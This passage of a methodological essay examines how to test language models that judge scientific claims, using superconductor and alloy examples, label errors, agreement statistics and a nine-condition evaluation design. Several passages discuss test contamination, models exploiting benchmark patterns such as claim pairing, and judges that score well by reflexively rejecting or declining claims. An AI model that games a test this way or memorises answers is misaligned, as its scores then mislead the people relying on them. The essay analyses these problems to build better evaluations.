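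Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20% before training and 77% after, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, the same trained model scored 46%, level with GPT-5, and the best trained version scored 49%. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably specific to language-processing benchmarks. The training and test pairs came from many of the same rankings, although the researchers kept the ideas separate.

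Mule and colleagues also made models choose between two ideas, but they presented each pair in both orders, which reveals one kind of doubt. A model that changes its answer when the ideas swap places has no firm preference. The trained models chose the same idea in both orders more than 85% of the time, though this consistency does not show that their choices were correct.

### Letting a model decline

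A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but only if the scoring makes this worthwhile. When a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing is always at least as good as declining. If a wrong answer instead loses k points and declining scores zero, a judge with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only when p is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3.

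*SciPredict* required a prediction for every task, but the ratings give a rough idea of how much the option to decline would have helped. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, experts who answered only the 49 tasks they rated most predictable would have gained 25 points. Gemini 3 Pro gave its top predictability rating to about 125 tasks and was right on a quarter of them, so it would have lost about 62 points under the same policy and done better by declining every task. But the experts' advantage depends on the puzzling predictability ratings. If they had answered only when they were most confident, they would have lost 8 points.

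Tests that let models decline, such as those by Joren and colleagues and by Pavlíček and colleagues, have mostly used other kinds of questions. How often a model declines is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows which items the evidence settles.

Researchers who control the evidence can know whether it is enough to settle a claim. If a model must judge the germanium claim only from the text it receives, it should decline when it sees a list of measurements and answer when it sees the transition temperatures. A model that declines both times is too cautious, and one that answers both times isn't checking whether the evidence is sufficient. Mohammadi and colleagues had both versions of the evidence, but they required their models to decide for or against the claim.

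## Where do the right answers come from, and has the model seen them?

An evaluator scores a verdict on the germanium claim by comparing it with a label taken from one paper. If the paper is wrong, a correct verdict is marked as an error. If the paper was in the model's training data, the model can match the label without judging the claim. How serious these problems are depends on where the labels come from.

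### Three sources of labels

| Source of the label | Typical error | How a good judge then appears |
|---|---|---|
| A result in a published paper | The paper is wrong, so an infeasible claim counts as feasible | Too strict |
| A false claim written by a model | The claim happens to be true, so a feasible claim counts as infeasible | Too lenient |
| An expert's opinion | The expert is mistaken, or knows a neighbouring field better than this one | Either |

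*Matter-of-Fact* takes its true claims from papers on a preprint server, where authors can post work without peer review, and uses a language model for its false ones. Jansen and colleagues filtered the papers, but none of the filters checked whether the findings held up. In July 2023, a Korean team posted preprints announcing LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor, and other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect. A claim from a preprint like that could have entered the dataset as "feasible". Costello and colleagues point to a collection of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, sorted by the reason for withdrawal, which could help screen out some bad papers but not those whose errors nobody has admitted.

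A different weakness is that some claims labeled false may be true. Suppose a paper reports that a battery keeps 80% of its capacity after 500 cycles, and the model writes a false version that says 90%. Another laboratory may already have reached 90% with a better coating, which would make the "infeasible" claim true. The experts who checked the labels would not have caught this, because they compared each claim only with its source paper.

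How much such errors matter depends on how good the judge is. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are unrelated to the judge's own mistakes, a judge with true accuracy a will score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 70% of the time scores 68%. A judge that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and half of its apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong. The models of early 2025 scored around 70% on *Matter-of-Fact*, so wrong labels are a minor concern for those results, though they would be a major one for a model that scored above 90%.

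### Claims written by experts

For *SFBench*, ten materials scientists wrote 197 new claims, 61 about lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about a family of superconductors called A15. Each claim has a score from -2 to +2 and a written explanation. One claim is that an aluminium alloy containing tiny heat-stable particles can keep its grains at 10 micrometres or less while stretching by more than 300%. The expert gave it +2 because commercial alloys already have grains that small and there is no reason to think the particles would enlarge them.

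In training sessions, the experts tried draft claims on a language model to learn what is difficult for such models. They could also start from claims that a model had drafted, but fewer than 10% of the final claims began that way. The experts did not discuss their claims with each other.

A second expert then scored each claim and sent questions and suggestions to its author. If one expert's score was positive and the other's negative, the author revised the wording and could also change the score. The second expert then scored the new version.

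### A superconductor made mostly of magnetic metals

One *SFBench* claim is that researchers have made high-entropy alloys, which mix five or more elements, from vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum, with the A15 crystal structure, and that these alloys superconduct at up to 5.18 kelvin. The expert scored it -2. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic, and magnetic fluctuations break up the electron pairs that carry current in a conventional superconductor. An alloy with up to 80% magnetic elements is therefore very unlikely to superconduct.

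The claim looks like an edited version of a real result. *Superconductivity in Cubic A15-type V–Nb–Mo–Ir–Pt High-Entropy Alloys* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported a maximum superconducting transition temperature of exactly 5.18 kelvin, for an alloy of 5% vanadium, 35% niobium, 35% molybdenum, 10% iridium and 15% platinum. Replacing the niobium, molybdenum and iridium with iron, cobalt and nickel would change 80% of the atoms, which matches the expert's figure.

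If so, the sentence is new, but memorized facts can still affect the verdict. A model that has memorized the real alloy might detect the swap and reject the claim. Another might have memorized only that some A15 alloy superconducts at 5.18 kelvin, and accept it. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some claims began as results in recent papers, and that finding the original paper would probably help a judge.

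The label is probably right, but it rests on an argument about plausibility. Magnetic elements don't always prevent superconductivity. *Superconductivity of high-entropy-alloy-type transition-metal zirconide (Fe,Co,Ni,Cu,Ga)Zr2* (Kasem, Arima and colleagues, 2022) reports a compound that contains iron, cobalt and nickel and superconducts at 2.9 kelvin. Those three elements make up only about 17% of its atoms, so it is weak evidence that an alloy with 80% magnetic elements would superconduct. Only an attempt to make the alloy could settle the matter.

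The scoring scale allows for this, since -2 means 95% confidence, not certainty. If the claims are spread evenly over the five scores, about 79 of them are scored -2 or +2. Around four of those labels should then be wrong, even if the experts were exactly as reliable as their stated confidence.

### What a kappa of 0.74 means

Costello and colleagues measured agreement between the experts with quadratic weighted kappa. Let D be the average squared difference between two experts' scores for the same claim, and let D₀ be the average they would get if their scores were paired at random. Then

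κ = 1 − D/D₀.

If both experts use the five scores equally often, D₀ is 4. Kappa was 0.56 after the first round of scoring and 0.74 after the revisions, which would put D at about 1.8 and then 1.0. With D at 1.0, the experts could have differed by one point on every claim, or they could have agreed exactly on 94% of the claims and given opposite extreme scores to the other 6%. Kappa would be the same in both cases, but in the second a dozen labels would be in serious dispute.

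Part of the rise from 0.56 to 0.74 came from real improvements to the claims. Two people who read an ambiguous sentence differently are judging different things, and the revisions removed some of that ambiguity. But the people who wrote the claims could also change their scores after reading the objections, so the final scores were no longer independent.

Rescoring only the disputed claims also raises kappa automatically. If experts' scores vary a little at random, some conflicting pairs will agree by luck the second time, while nobody rechecks the pairs that agreed by luck the first time. So 0.56 is probably the better guide to how far two experts would agree on a claim from outside, such as one in a press release. Revising for agreement may also have removed disputes that reflected real scientific uncertainty, which a judge needs to recognise too.

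High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, either. The ten experts covered four fields, so only a few people set the labels in each, and a mistaken belief that they shared would raise kappa. The experts also tended to write about their own narrow specialities, so Costello and colleagues had to ask for claims that others in the same field could reasonably assess.

DARPA's kappa target for the last stage of SciFy, 0.8, is higher than the experts' agreement with each other on *SFBench*. A judge could still reach it. If the experts' errors are independent, an error-free judge would agree with one expert at a kappa of about 0.85, because only the expert would make mistakes. However, the last stage covers quantum computing, where experts may agree more or less than they do about materials.

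The baseline scores for *SFBench* come from three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, which had solved examples but no web search. Kappa improved with each newer model but remained below the agreement between experts. Costello and colleagues present the values only in a chart. Each model was consistent over three runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5, so averaging more runs would remove little of the error. No scores for newer models appear to have been published by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether current models match the experts.

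### Why the hard claims tend to be infeasible

The experts found it much easier to write difficult infeasible claims than difficult feasible ones. For example, they could raise the share of one element in an alloy until the metal became brittle, then claim that someone had used it where only a ductile metal would work. Usually no literature existed on the new alloy, so a judge would have to work out the problem, but other experts readily agreed on the answer. New feasible claims tended to be either obviously feasible or so uncertain that the experts wanted experimental evidence before agreeing.

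This can reward a judge for being suspicious. Suppose a test has 100 claims, and a judge recognises the right answer to every easy one but can only guess at the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible claims | 40 | 10 |
| Infeasible claims | 20 | 30 |

The judge scores 90% if it rejects every claim it can't assess and 70% if it accepts them all, even though it is no better at assessing the hard claims in the first case. Including equal numbers of feasible and infeasible claims doesn't prevent this difference, and neither does the roughly even spread of scores in *SFBench*. A laboratory that filtered ideas with a judge that rejected puzzling claims would lose every feasible idea that wasn't obvious, and those are the ideas it most needs help finding.

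The rules for grading explanations may favour infeasible claims too. Experts grade each explanation for correctness and completeness, on five levels. An explanation of why a claim is infeasible is complete if it gives one sufficient reason. For a claim with a score of 0 or more, the explanation must cover every aspect the expert considers crucial. The rule makes sense because one impossible step is enough to make a claim infeasible, but it makes full marks easier to earn on infeasible claims.

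Published papers often report results that specialists would not have predicted, so they can supply the kind of claims the experts struggled to write. A test could combine feasible claims from papers with infeasible ones from experts, but the model might then learn to recognise a claim's source from its style. The same kind of leak arose when researchers merged SciFact with CliniFact.

### Had the models read the papers?

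When labels come from papers, a model may have seen the results in training. To test for this, Jansen and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on claims from papers written before and after its knowledge cutoff. The models were given solved examples and could reconsider their answers, but could not use search. We calculated the margins in the last column ourselves, assuming the claims are independent.

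| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | September 2023 | 66.1% of 3,236 | 66.4% of 5,124 | +0.3 ± 2.1 |
| o4-mini | May 2024 | 69.4% of 5,168 | 70.5% of 3,192 | +1.1 ± 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | 67.2% of 6,130 | 66.1% of 2,230 | -1.1 ± 2.3 |

If memory had helped, accuracy should have fallen after the cutoff, but only Sonnet's did. These results make heavy memorisation unlikely. Sonnet scored 100% on a subset of claims when it had the source paper, so a model that remembered a paper well should do far better than 66%. Even a fall of 3.4 points, the largest the margin allows, would mean Sonnet could use its memory of only about one paper in ten.

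That calculation assumes that the earlier and later claims are equally hard. If the later ones were easier, that could hide a benefit from memory. The existing results would allow a better test, because papers published between the two cutoffs, September 2023 and October 2024, were new to GPT-4o-mini but possibly familiar to Sonnet. If memory matters, Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o-mini should be larger on those papers than on later ones. Jansen and colleagues don't break the results down this way.

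Accuracy can also stay the same before and after the cutoff even if the model remembers some of the earlier papers. Each true claim has a false counterpart about the same material, and a model that vaguely remembers the paper might accept both because both seem familiar. Its extra correct answers on true claims would then be offset by extra errors on false ones. Comparing the acceptance rates before and after the cutoff would reveal this.

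The larger difficulty is that the result applies to models from 2024 and early 2025. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five newer AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without access to the web. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The open model GLM 5.3 did better without the web, solving 26 instead of 21. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and the prompts mostly didn't include these formulas, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The agents may have derived some of the formulas themselves, and each ran only once. Even so, current models may know the *Matter-of-Fact* papers, which all date from April 2025 or earlier. They may also have seen the benchmark itself, which is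 online with its labels.

The model may use its knowledge of the literature. To judge the germanium claim, it should know how LaRu₃Si₂ behaves, as a physicist would. But the test is spoiled if the model has already seen the answer, either in the paper that reports the result or in the benchmark's own files.

### New, recent and private claims

Experts wrote new claims for *SFBench*, so models trained before then could not have seen them. But the claims, scores and explanations are now online, so later models may train on them. Writing replacements takes a lot of expert time.

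A later model can also be marked wrong for a correct answer. If someone discovered how to make one of the infeasible claims work after the claims were labeled, a model with access to that discovery would correctly judge the claim feasible and contradict the label. Costello and colleagues therefore require systems to use only information from before the date of the labels. A developer can impose that limit on a search tool, but not easily on what a model learned in training.

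Claims from recent papers are easier to collect, but later models may be trained on those papers. The *SciPredict* papers were too new to be in the training data of the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, but training data from 2026 may include all of them.

Claims stay useful as tests for longer if they are kept private. In some evaluations, developers submit their whole system and the evaluator runs it on data that nobody outside has seen. *SFBench* doesn't do this, and it is difficult to do with commercial models, which normally run on their owners' computers, so the evaluator has to send the claims to the company and trust it not to train on them. Even unpublished answers can leak before a test begins. Chandra and colleagues can't rule this out for their physics problems, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve them.

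Secrecy also makes labels harder to correct, because outsiders can't examine them.

### When the model is right and the label is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* shows how much that matters once models become strong. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems with definite answers that nobody could look up or guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When an answer was a formula, the researchers usually asked for its value at particular inputs, so they could grade it without relying on another model's judgement.

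GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, but the graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer proved right in every case, so the experts' original solutions had contained more errors than Astra's answers.

This is good evidence that Astra was right, because a corrected calculation is very unlikely to match Astra's unguessable answer by chance. But rechecking only the disagreements can't lower a model's score. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Shared mistakes are a real possibility when some experts have worked with AI tools.

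The corrected set still has some doubtful items. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the researchers accepted the different choices the agents had made. The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording.

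Feasibility labels are harder to correct than physics solutions. If a strong model produced an argument that the iron, cobalt and nickel alloy could superconduct, the expert could weigh it but probably couldn't settle the question with a calculation. A persuasive argument might then lead the expert to replace a correct label with a wrong one. The person who checked *Matter-of-Fact* also changed some verdicts after seeing a model's explanation, but could look up the disputed evidence in the source paper. SciFy experts changed some of their assessments after seeing the AI analysis, by Clayton Kerce's account in Scientific American, but they had no single paper that would settle the matter. It would be fairer to give both arguments to another expert without revealing which came from the model, and to include some claims on which the model and the label agreed.

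## What should a diagnostic evaluation contain?

The germanium claim is labelled with the wrong answer. It has so far counted as infeasible because Mohammadi and colleagues present it that way in their audit. The extracted outcome is that the transition temperature does not increase, and the auditors passed the extraction on both coverage and precision. But the source is almost certainly *Enhanced superconductivity in LaRu3Si2 by chemical pressure tuning of kagome flat bands* (Misawa, Kriener and colleagues, 2025), which matches the claim's compound, germanium content and two temperatures. It reports that replacing 7% of the silicon with germanium raised the transition temperature from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin.

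The claim is therefore feasible in the later-paper sense, and a careful judge that sees the real outcome should accept it. The extraction also mentions resistivity measurements, whereas Misawa and colleagues describe X-ray diffraction, magnetisation and specific heat. The audit doesn't name the source paper, so someone may have mixed up two papers, or the extracting model may have invented the outcome. The label is wrong if *Matter-of-Fact* marks the claim infeasible, but if it marks the claim feasible, a model lost a mark for reading the extracted outcome correctly.

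Errors like this could help explain why the five models scored only about 0.66 with outcomes. A judge that always followed the summaries would score about 0.66 if a third of the summaries pointed the wrong way. One known case isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are, but it does show that an evaluation needs a better check on its evidence.

### A claim and its opposite

A diagnostic evaluation should pair the real claim with a false counterpart, such as the claim that the same substitution lowers the transition temperature from 6.6 to 6.1 kelvin. The judge sees only one at a time. Without the counterpart, a judge that accepts every claim would get a perfect score on this item. Jansen and colleagues already pair true and false claims, and they credit the method to Saakyan and colleagues, who built a dataset of COVID-19 claims in 2021.

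A diagnostic evaluation should include pairs of claims that can't both be true. A consistent judge gives the two claims probabilities that add up to 100% or less, so a judge that gives each of them 70% is inconsistent. An evaluator can check this without knowing which claim, if either, is true.

A well-informed judge might doubt that the temperature rises before it sees any evidence. *Superconducting dome and structural changes in LaRu3Si2 under pressure* (2025) summarises earlier work in which replacing some of the lanthanum or ruthenium lowered the transition temperature, slowly for most elements and quickly for iron. Those results are only a loose guide, because germanium replaces silicon instead and is chemically similar to it. A probability of perhaps 40% for the rise would be reasonable. The figure of 7.1 kelvin doesn't help much, because published values for the undoped compound vary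 and some are close to 7.

### The nine conditions

The table shows how a careful judge and a judge using a shortcut would respond to the two claims, "rise" and "fall". The last row uses a third claim.

| Condition | Careful judge | Shortcut | Failure isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | Gives probabilities that add up to 100% or less | Accepts both because each sounds like a finding | Leaning towards "feasible" |
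| Experiments only | Keeps the same probabilities | Accepts both more readily | Treating the existence of an experiment as support |
| Outcomes only | Accepts the rise and rejects the fall | Accepts both because the text concerns the same material | Matching on topic |
| Experiments and outcomes | Answers as with outcomes only | Becomes less accurate than with outcomes only | Distraction by extra text |
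| Whole paper | Answers as with outcomes only | Overlooks the result and guesses | Failing to find a result in a long text |
| Deciding result removed | Says that the text doesn't settle either claim | Answers as confidently as before | Overcommitting to fragments |
| Result on the wrong variable: iron lowers the temperature | Changes its probabilities very little | Rejects the rise and accepts the fall | Not checking whether the evidence tests the claim |
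| Reversed result: germanium lowers the temperature | Accepts the fall, if told to trust the text | Repeats its claim-only answer | Ignoring the text |
| One minor part of the claim altered | Rejects the altered claim | Accepts it because the temperatures match | Checking only the most prominent part |

Each condition needs the right comparison. An evaluation can measure the effect of the experiments by comparing the condition that includes them with the claim-only condition. To measure what experiments add to outcomes, it must compare the condition that includes both with the one that includes only outcomes. If a judge succeeds with the whole paper but fails with the summary, the summary was probably bad.

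The experiment descriptions need careful editing to remove any results. Misawa and colleagues made samples with 0, 2, 5 and 7% germanium and stopped at 7% because no more would dissolve. The description should list the samples but leave out the solubility limit, which is a result.

*Microscopic study of the impurity effect in the kagome superconductor La(Ru1-xFex)3Si2* (2023) supplies a real finding for the wrong-variable condition. Iron suppressed superconductivity in samples where it replaced up to 5% of the ruthenium. A judge may reasonably treat this as slight evidence that disturbing the crystal harms superconductivity, but it isn't a test of germanium. A second version should keep the germanium and change the measurement, for instance by reporting only that the crystal expands. Together, the two versions test whether a judge accounts for which element changed and what the researchers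 measured.

The same paper also reports that germanium pushed apart the crystal's flat layers of ruthenium atoms but hardly changed the spacing between atoms within each layer. The altered claim is that germanium raises the temperature from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin and widens the spacing within the layers. The judge must see the results for both temperature and spacing. Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of test for claim verification. The test also needs a true claim of the same length, here that germanium raises the temperature by the same amount and pushes the layers apart, because a judge might reject longer claims more often.

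### Random omission and removal of the deciding result

Mohammadi and colleagues removed half of the evidence at random, so their average scores combine cases where the deciding outcome remained with cases where it was removed.

To test whether a judge relies on the deciding result, the evaluator should remove that result from the evidence. In a separate condition, the evaluator should leave it in place and remove a different outcome of about the same length. If accuracy falls equally in both conditions, the judge is reacting to missing text in general rather than to the loss of the deciding result.

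The existing experiment might already contain much of this comparison. The researchers drew five random halves for each claim, using published random seeds. For a claim with four outcomes, the deciding one has a 2/32 chance (about 6%) of appearing in all five halves or in none, so about 94% of such claims would have some halves with it and some without. If the researchers kept the models' answers, someone could mark the deciding outcomes and compare the two groups of halves without running a model again.

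Removing a result from a whole paper takes more work. Misawa and colleagues announce the rise in their title and repeat it in the abstract, the main text, a figure and a table. An evaluator who deleted only the sentence in the main text would leave the result in the other four places.

The remaining evidence can still be informative. The paper reports that germanium raised the density of states, roughly the number of electrons available for superconductivity, by about 14%. In standard theory, this tends to raise the transition temperature. But the Debye temperature, which reflects how stiff the crystal is, fell from 405 to 384 kelvin, which tends to lower the transition temperature. A careful judge would lean a little towards a rise in transition temperature and say that the text doesn't settle the matter. An evaluator who expected a probability of exactly 50% would mark this good reasoning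 as an error.

A more severe version of the same test replaces all the real evidence with irrelevant text, as Pavlíček and colleagues did for general fact-checking.

### Should a judge follow a reversed result?

Suppose the judge is shown a statement that germanium lowered the transition temperature to 6.1 kelvin. If it still accepts the claim that germanium raised the temperature, it may have ignored the statement or rejected it for good reason.

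The right response depends on how confident the judge was and how reliable such results are. If they show the correct direction 95% of the time, a result against the rise divides the odds of a rise by 19. A judge that started at 40% should fall to about 3%, while one that started at 99% should fall only to about 84% and still accept the claim. In general, a judge should side with a contrary result if the result's reliability is higher than the judge's initial confidence.

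A judge should therefore follow the reversed result about germanium unless it learned the original result in training. Models in use in December 2026 may well have done so, because the preprint dates from March 2025. A good judge would also doubt any text that contradicts well-established physics, such as a single summary reporting that LaRu₃Si₂ superconducts at room temperature.

The instructions to the judge can determine which ability the evaluator tests. One version should tell the judge to assume that the reported results are accurate. This tests reading, and the only right answer is to accept the fall and reject the rise. Another version should say that the report may contain errors and that the judge should use everything it knows. This tests how the judge weighs evidence. Because no single verdict is correct for every judge, the evaluator can check that the judge's probability moves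 in the right direction, and that it moves further when three laboratories report the result than when one does.

The published prompt from Mohammadi and colleagues falls between these two versions because it doesn't specify whether the model may use its background knowledge to doubt the evidence. So two sensible judges could give different verdicts on the same reversed result.

Evaluators can borrow methods for this condition from *SciClaimEval*, which uses edited tables and figures, and from the fact-checking study that separates persistence from correction. There is a small risk that an invented result about a real compound could end up in a database or in training data, so evaluators should mark these texts as altered in their own files and keep them private. Using an invented compound would avoid this risk and the problem of memory, but it would make a judge's knowledge of chemistry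 less useful.

### Two answers instead of one

For each claim, the judge should give a probability that the claim is feasible and state separately whether the text settles the question. A model that recalls the germanium paper could give the rise a probability of 99% and still report that a list of measurements doesn't establish it. If it had to choose one of "feasible", "infeasible" and "evidence insufficient", it couldn't report both.

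An evaluator can turn the probabilities into verdicts at any threshold, calculate discrimination and acceptance rates, and score the probabilities themselves with the Brier score. The evaluator should publish the acceptance rates for true and false claims in every condition, so readers don't have to reconstruct them from accuracy and MCC.

Mohammadi and colleagues defend their yes-or-no format by arguing that extra categories would add variation that is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence, and by noting that their datasets have no labels for uncertain or partly supported claims. The concern about variation is fair, but collecting the two answers separately largely addresses it. The missing labels are less of an obstacle, because an evaluator who removes the deciding result knows that the remaining text is insufficient and can label it that way.

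The evaluation should include equal numbers of true claims that look unlikely and false claims that look plausible. Otherwise a judge can do well by rejecting claims that look unlikely. Each label needs a named source and a date, and someone should check it against the source before the test begins.

### Checking the summaries

If auditors check five random summaries and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they check 100 and find none, the limit falls to 3%. These limits apply only to random samples, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe theirs as targeted.

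Ho and colleagues have an automatic check that might have caught the germanium error. They split each extracted proposal into single claims, look for supporting passages in the paper and reject the extraction if fewer than 70% of the claims have support. No passage in the germanium paper supports the claim that the temperature doesn't rise. But a summary of ten claims with only that error would have 90% support and pass. The deciding result therefore needs its own check, with no tolerance for error.

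Two people can check whether a summary preserves what a judge needs from the paper. One judges the claim after reading only the summary, and the other after reading the whole paper. Neither should know the claim's label or author. If their judgments differ, the summary has lost or changed something important.

### Prompts, repeated runs and experts

The evaluation should use at least three prompt wordings: a neutral one, a strict one, and one that says results may be missing and invites the judge to use its background knowledge. The third would test whether the instruction to rely on the evidence caused Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy to fall when it was given experiment descriptions. A failure that appears under only one wording probably comes from the prompt, while one that appears under all three, with similar discrimination each time, more likely comes from the model.

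Repeating a prompt measures the stability of a judge's answers. *When Stability Fails* tests how models prioritise genes from fixed statistical data, and it separates stability from correctness, sensitivity to the prompt and the validity of the output. A judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers are not a reason to trust it. Evaluators should also count answers that contain no usable verdict. Such answers may explain the impossible macro-F1 scores in the feasibility study.

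Without human scores, a poor result is hard to interpret. A model that gets 60% on claims with the deciding result removed might be failing, or it might be doing as well as anyone could. The human scores should come from experts who see the same text and instructions as the models, with no search and no knowledge of the source paper. Ho and colleagues came close to this, but they assigned each proposal to a single expert, so we can't tell from their data how often two experts would disagree.

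Experts also remember what they have read. A model can judge the germanium claim nine times in separate calls, but a physicist who has seen the outcome can no longer judge the claim on its own. Each expert should therefore see only one claim from each pair, in only one condition.

Testing experts in every condition would take a lot of their time, but their judgements are most useful in the three conditions where the right level of confidence is unclear: the claim alone, the experiments alone, and the evidence without its deciding result. With 100 pairs of claims and two experts judging each claim in each of these conditions, that comes to 1,200 judgements, or 200 hours at ten minutes each.

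### How many claims?

When the same claims appear in two conditions, only those on which the verdict changes can affect the difference in accuracy. Let p be the share of verdicts that differ between the conditions, and δ the change in accuracy that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of claims needed is approximately

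n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / δ² = 7.85p / δ².

If verdicts differ on 20% of claims, detecting a two-point change in accuracy takes about 3,900 claims, and about 780 verdicts would change. If accuracy fell by two points, 429 verdicts would change from right to wrong and 351 from wrong to right, a difference of 78. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 28 (√780), so a difference of 78 would be detectable most of the time.

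| Change in accuracy | 10% of verdicts differ | 20% differ | 30% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |

A figure of 20% is realistic, since adding a search changed at least 22% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's verdicts on *Matter-of-Fact*. At that rate, the 615 items Mohammadi and colleagues used were enough to detect changes of about five points.

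These numbers assume that the claims are independent. With 17 claims per paper, as in *Matter-of-Fact*, a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same paper would require 1.8 times as many claims, or about 7,000 instead of 3,900. It is better to take one pair from each of many papers. With nine conditions and several prompts, the evaluator should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because some differences will look significant by chance.

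Using the judge's probabilities can reduce the number of claims needed. If the evidence moves the probability of the right answer by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 785 claims would be enough to detect the change. This would measure the judge's confidence rather than its accuracy, but confidence is often what the evaluator wants to measure when asking, for example, whether experiment descriptions mislead a model.

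### When true hypotheses are rare

A test with equal numbers of true and false hypotheses can make a filter look far more useful than it is. A filter that accepts 60% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones would do well on such a test, where 75% of the hypotheses it accepts would be true. But if only 1% of hypotheses are true, as in the scenario that Jansen and colleagues consider, a pool of 10,000 contains 100 true ones and 9,900 false ones. The same filter would accept 60 of the true ones and 1,980 of the false ones, so only about 3% of the hypotheses it accepts would be true.

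When the filter accepts a hypothesis, the odds that the hypothesis is true are multiplied by 60/20, or 3. This is still useful, but acceptance alone does not show that a hypothesis is probably true.

Half of the shortlist would be true only if acceptance multiplied a hypothesis's odds of being true by 99. A filter that accepts 60% of true hypotheses would then have to accept no more than about 0.6% of false ones. Running two filters in a row would produce a shortlist that is about 8% true if their errors were independent, but the share would probably be lower because two language models often make the same mistakes.

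With 100 false claims, an evaluator can't tell a filter that accepts 0.6% of them from one that accepts 2%, because both would usually accept none, one or two. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter accepts no more than 0.6% of false claims would require testing it on about 500 and seeing it accept none. The claims should also resemble the ideas that the laboratory's own system generates, because a model's edited version of a published finding may be much harder or easier to reject than a typical bad hypothesis.

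### Objections

Some of the conditions are artificial, since scientists rarely receive a result without the procedure and nobody deliberately gives them a reversed one. These conditions are useful because each creates a known problem, which is difficult to arrange with natural texts. Similar situations also occur in practice. Scientists read plans before any results exist and abstracts that leave out the methods, and the germanium extraction shows that a system can accidentally reverse a finding and pass it to a judge as fact.

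A judge model may notice that a text looks incomplete or edited and respond to that instead of to its content. After the model has answered, the evaluator can ask whether the text looked that way. The evaluation should also include texts that have been reworded without changing their meaning. If accuracy falls on those too, the editing itself is causing some of the drop.

Expert work is the main expense. Nine conditions, 3,900 claims and three prompts require about 105,000 model calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with solved examples cost $44 per 1,000 claims in 2025, so the calls would cost about $4,600. The whole-paper condition would cost more, which is why Jansen and colleagues tested Sonnet on only part of the dataset when they supplied the source papers. *SciPredict* cost about $830 per task, and at that rate expert work on 3,900 tasks would cost over $3 million. A practical design would use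 model-written pairs for the large sample, with humans auditing a random subset, and use experts for only a few hundred claims.

Developers could also train their models on the test. Once the format is public, a model might learn that texts without numbers never settle a claim, or that every true claim is paired with a false one. *SciTrue* raised its score considerably by using the pairing rule in *SciClaimEval*. Evaluators can make these patterns harder to exploit by keeping the items private, drawing new ones from recent papers and sometimes putting the result in the description of the procedure.

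Some training of this kind would be welcome, because learning to disregard irrelevant results is useful. To check whether the skill transfers, an evaluator could let developers train models on examples about superconductors, then test them on examples about batteries with a kind of alteration they haven't seen. This check matters because when Liu and colleagues trained a small model on their hard claims, the training mostly made it reject more claims.

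### Why end-to-end tests remain necessary

A judge could answer correctly in all nine conditions and still get the germanium claim wrong in practice. Before March 2025, a search for similar work would mostly have found studies in which replacing the lanthanum or ruthenium lowered the transition temperature. A careful judge could have read those papers correctly, weighed them sensibly and rejected a claim that turned out to be true. The laboratory would then have missed a discovery because of a kind of error that the controlled conditions don't measure.

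Only an end-to-end test shows how often that happens. It also covers the parts that a controlled-evidence test leaves out, such as the search queries, the date filter and the software rules that can override a verdict.

The two kinds of test can share material. If the system saves the passages behind each verdict, an evaluator can take a claim the system got wrong, add the missing result and rerun the last step. If the verdict changes, the search probably caused the error. If it doesn't, the evaluator can run the same claim through the nine conditions to see how the judge handles evidence that should have settled it.
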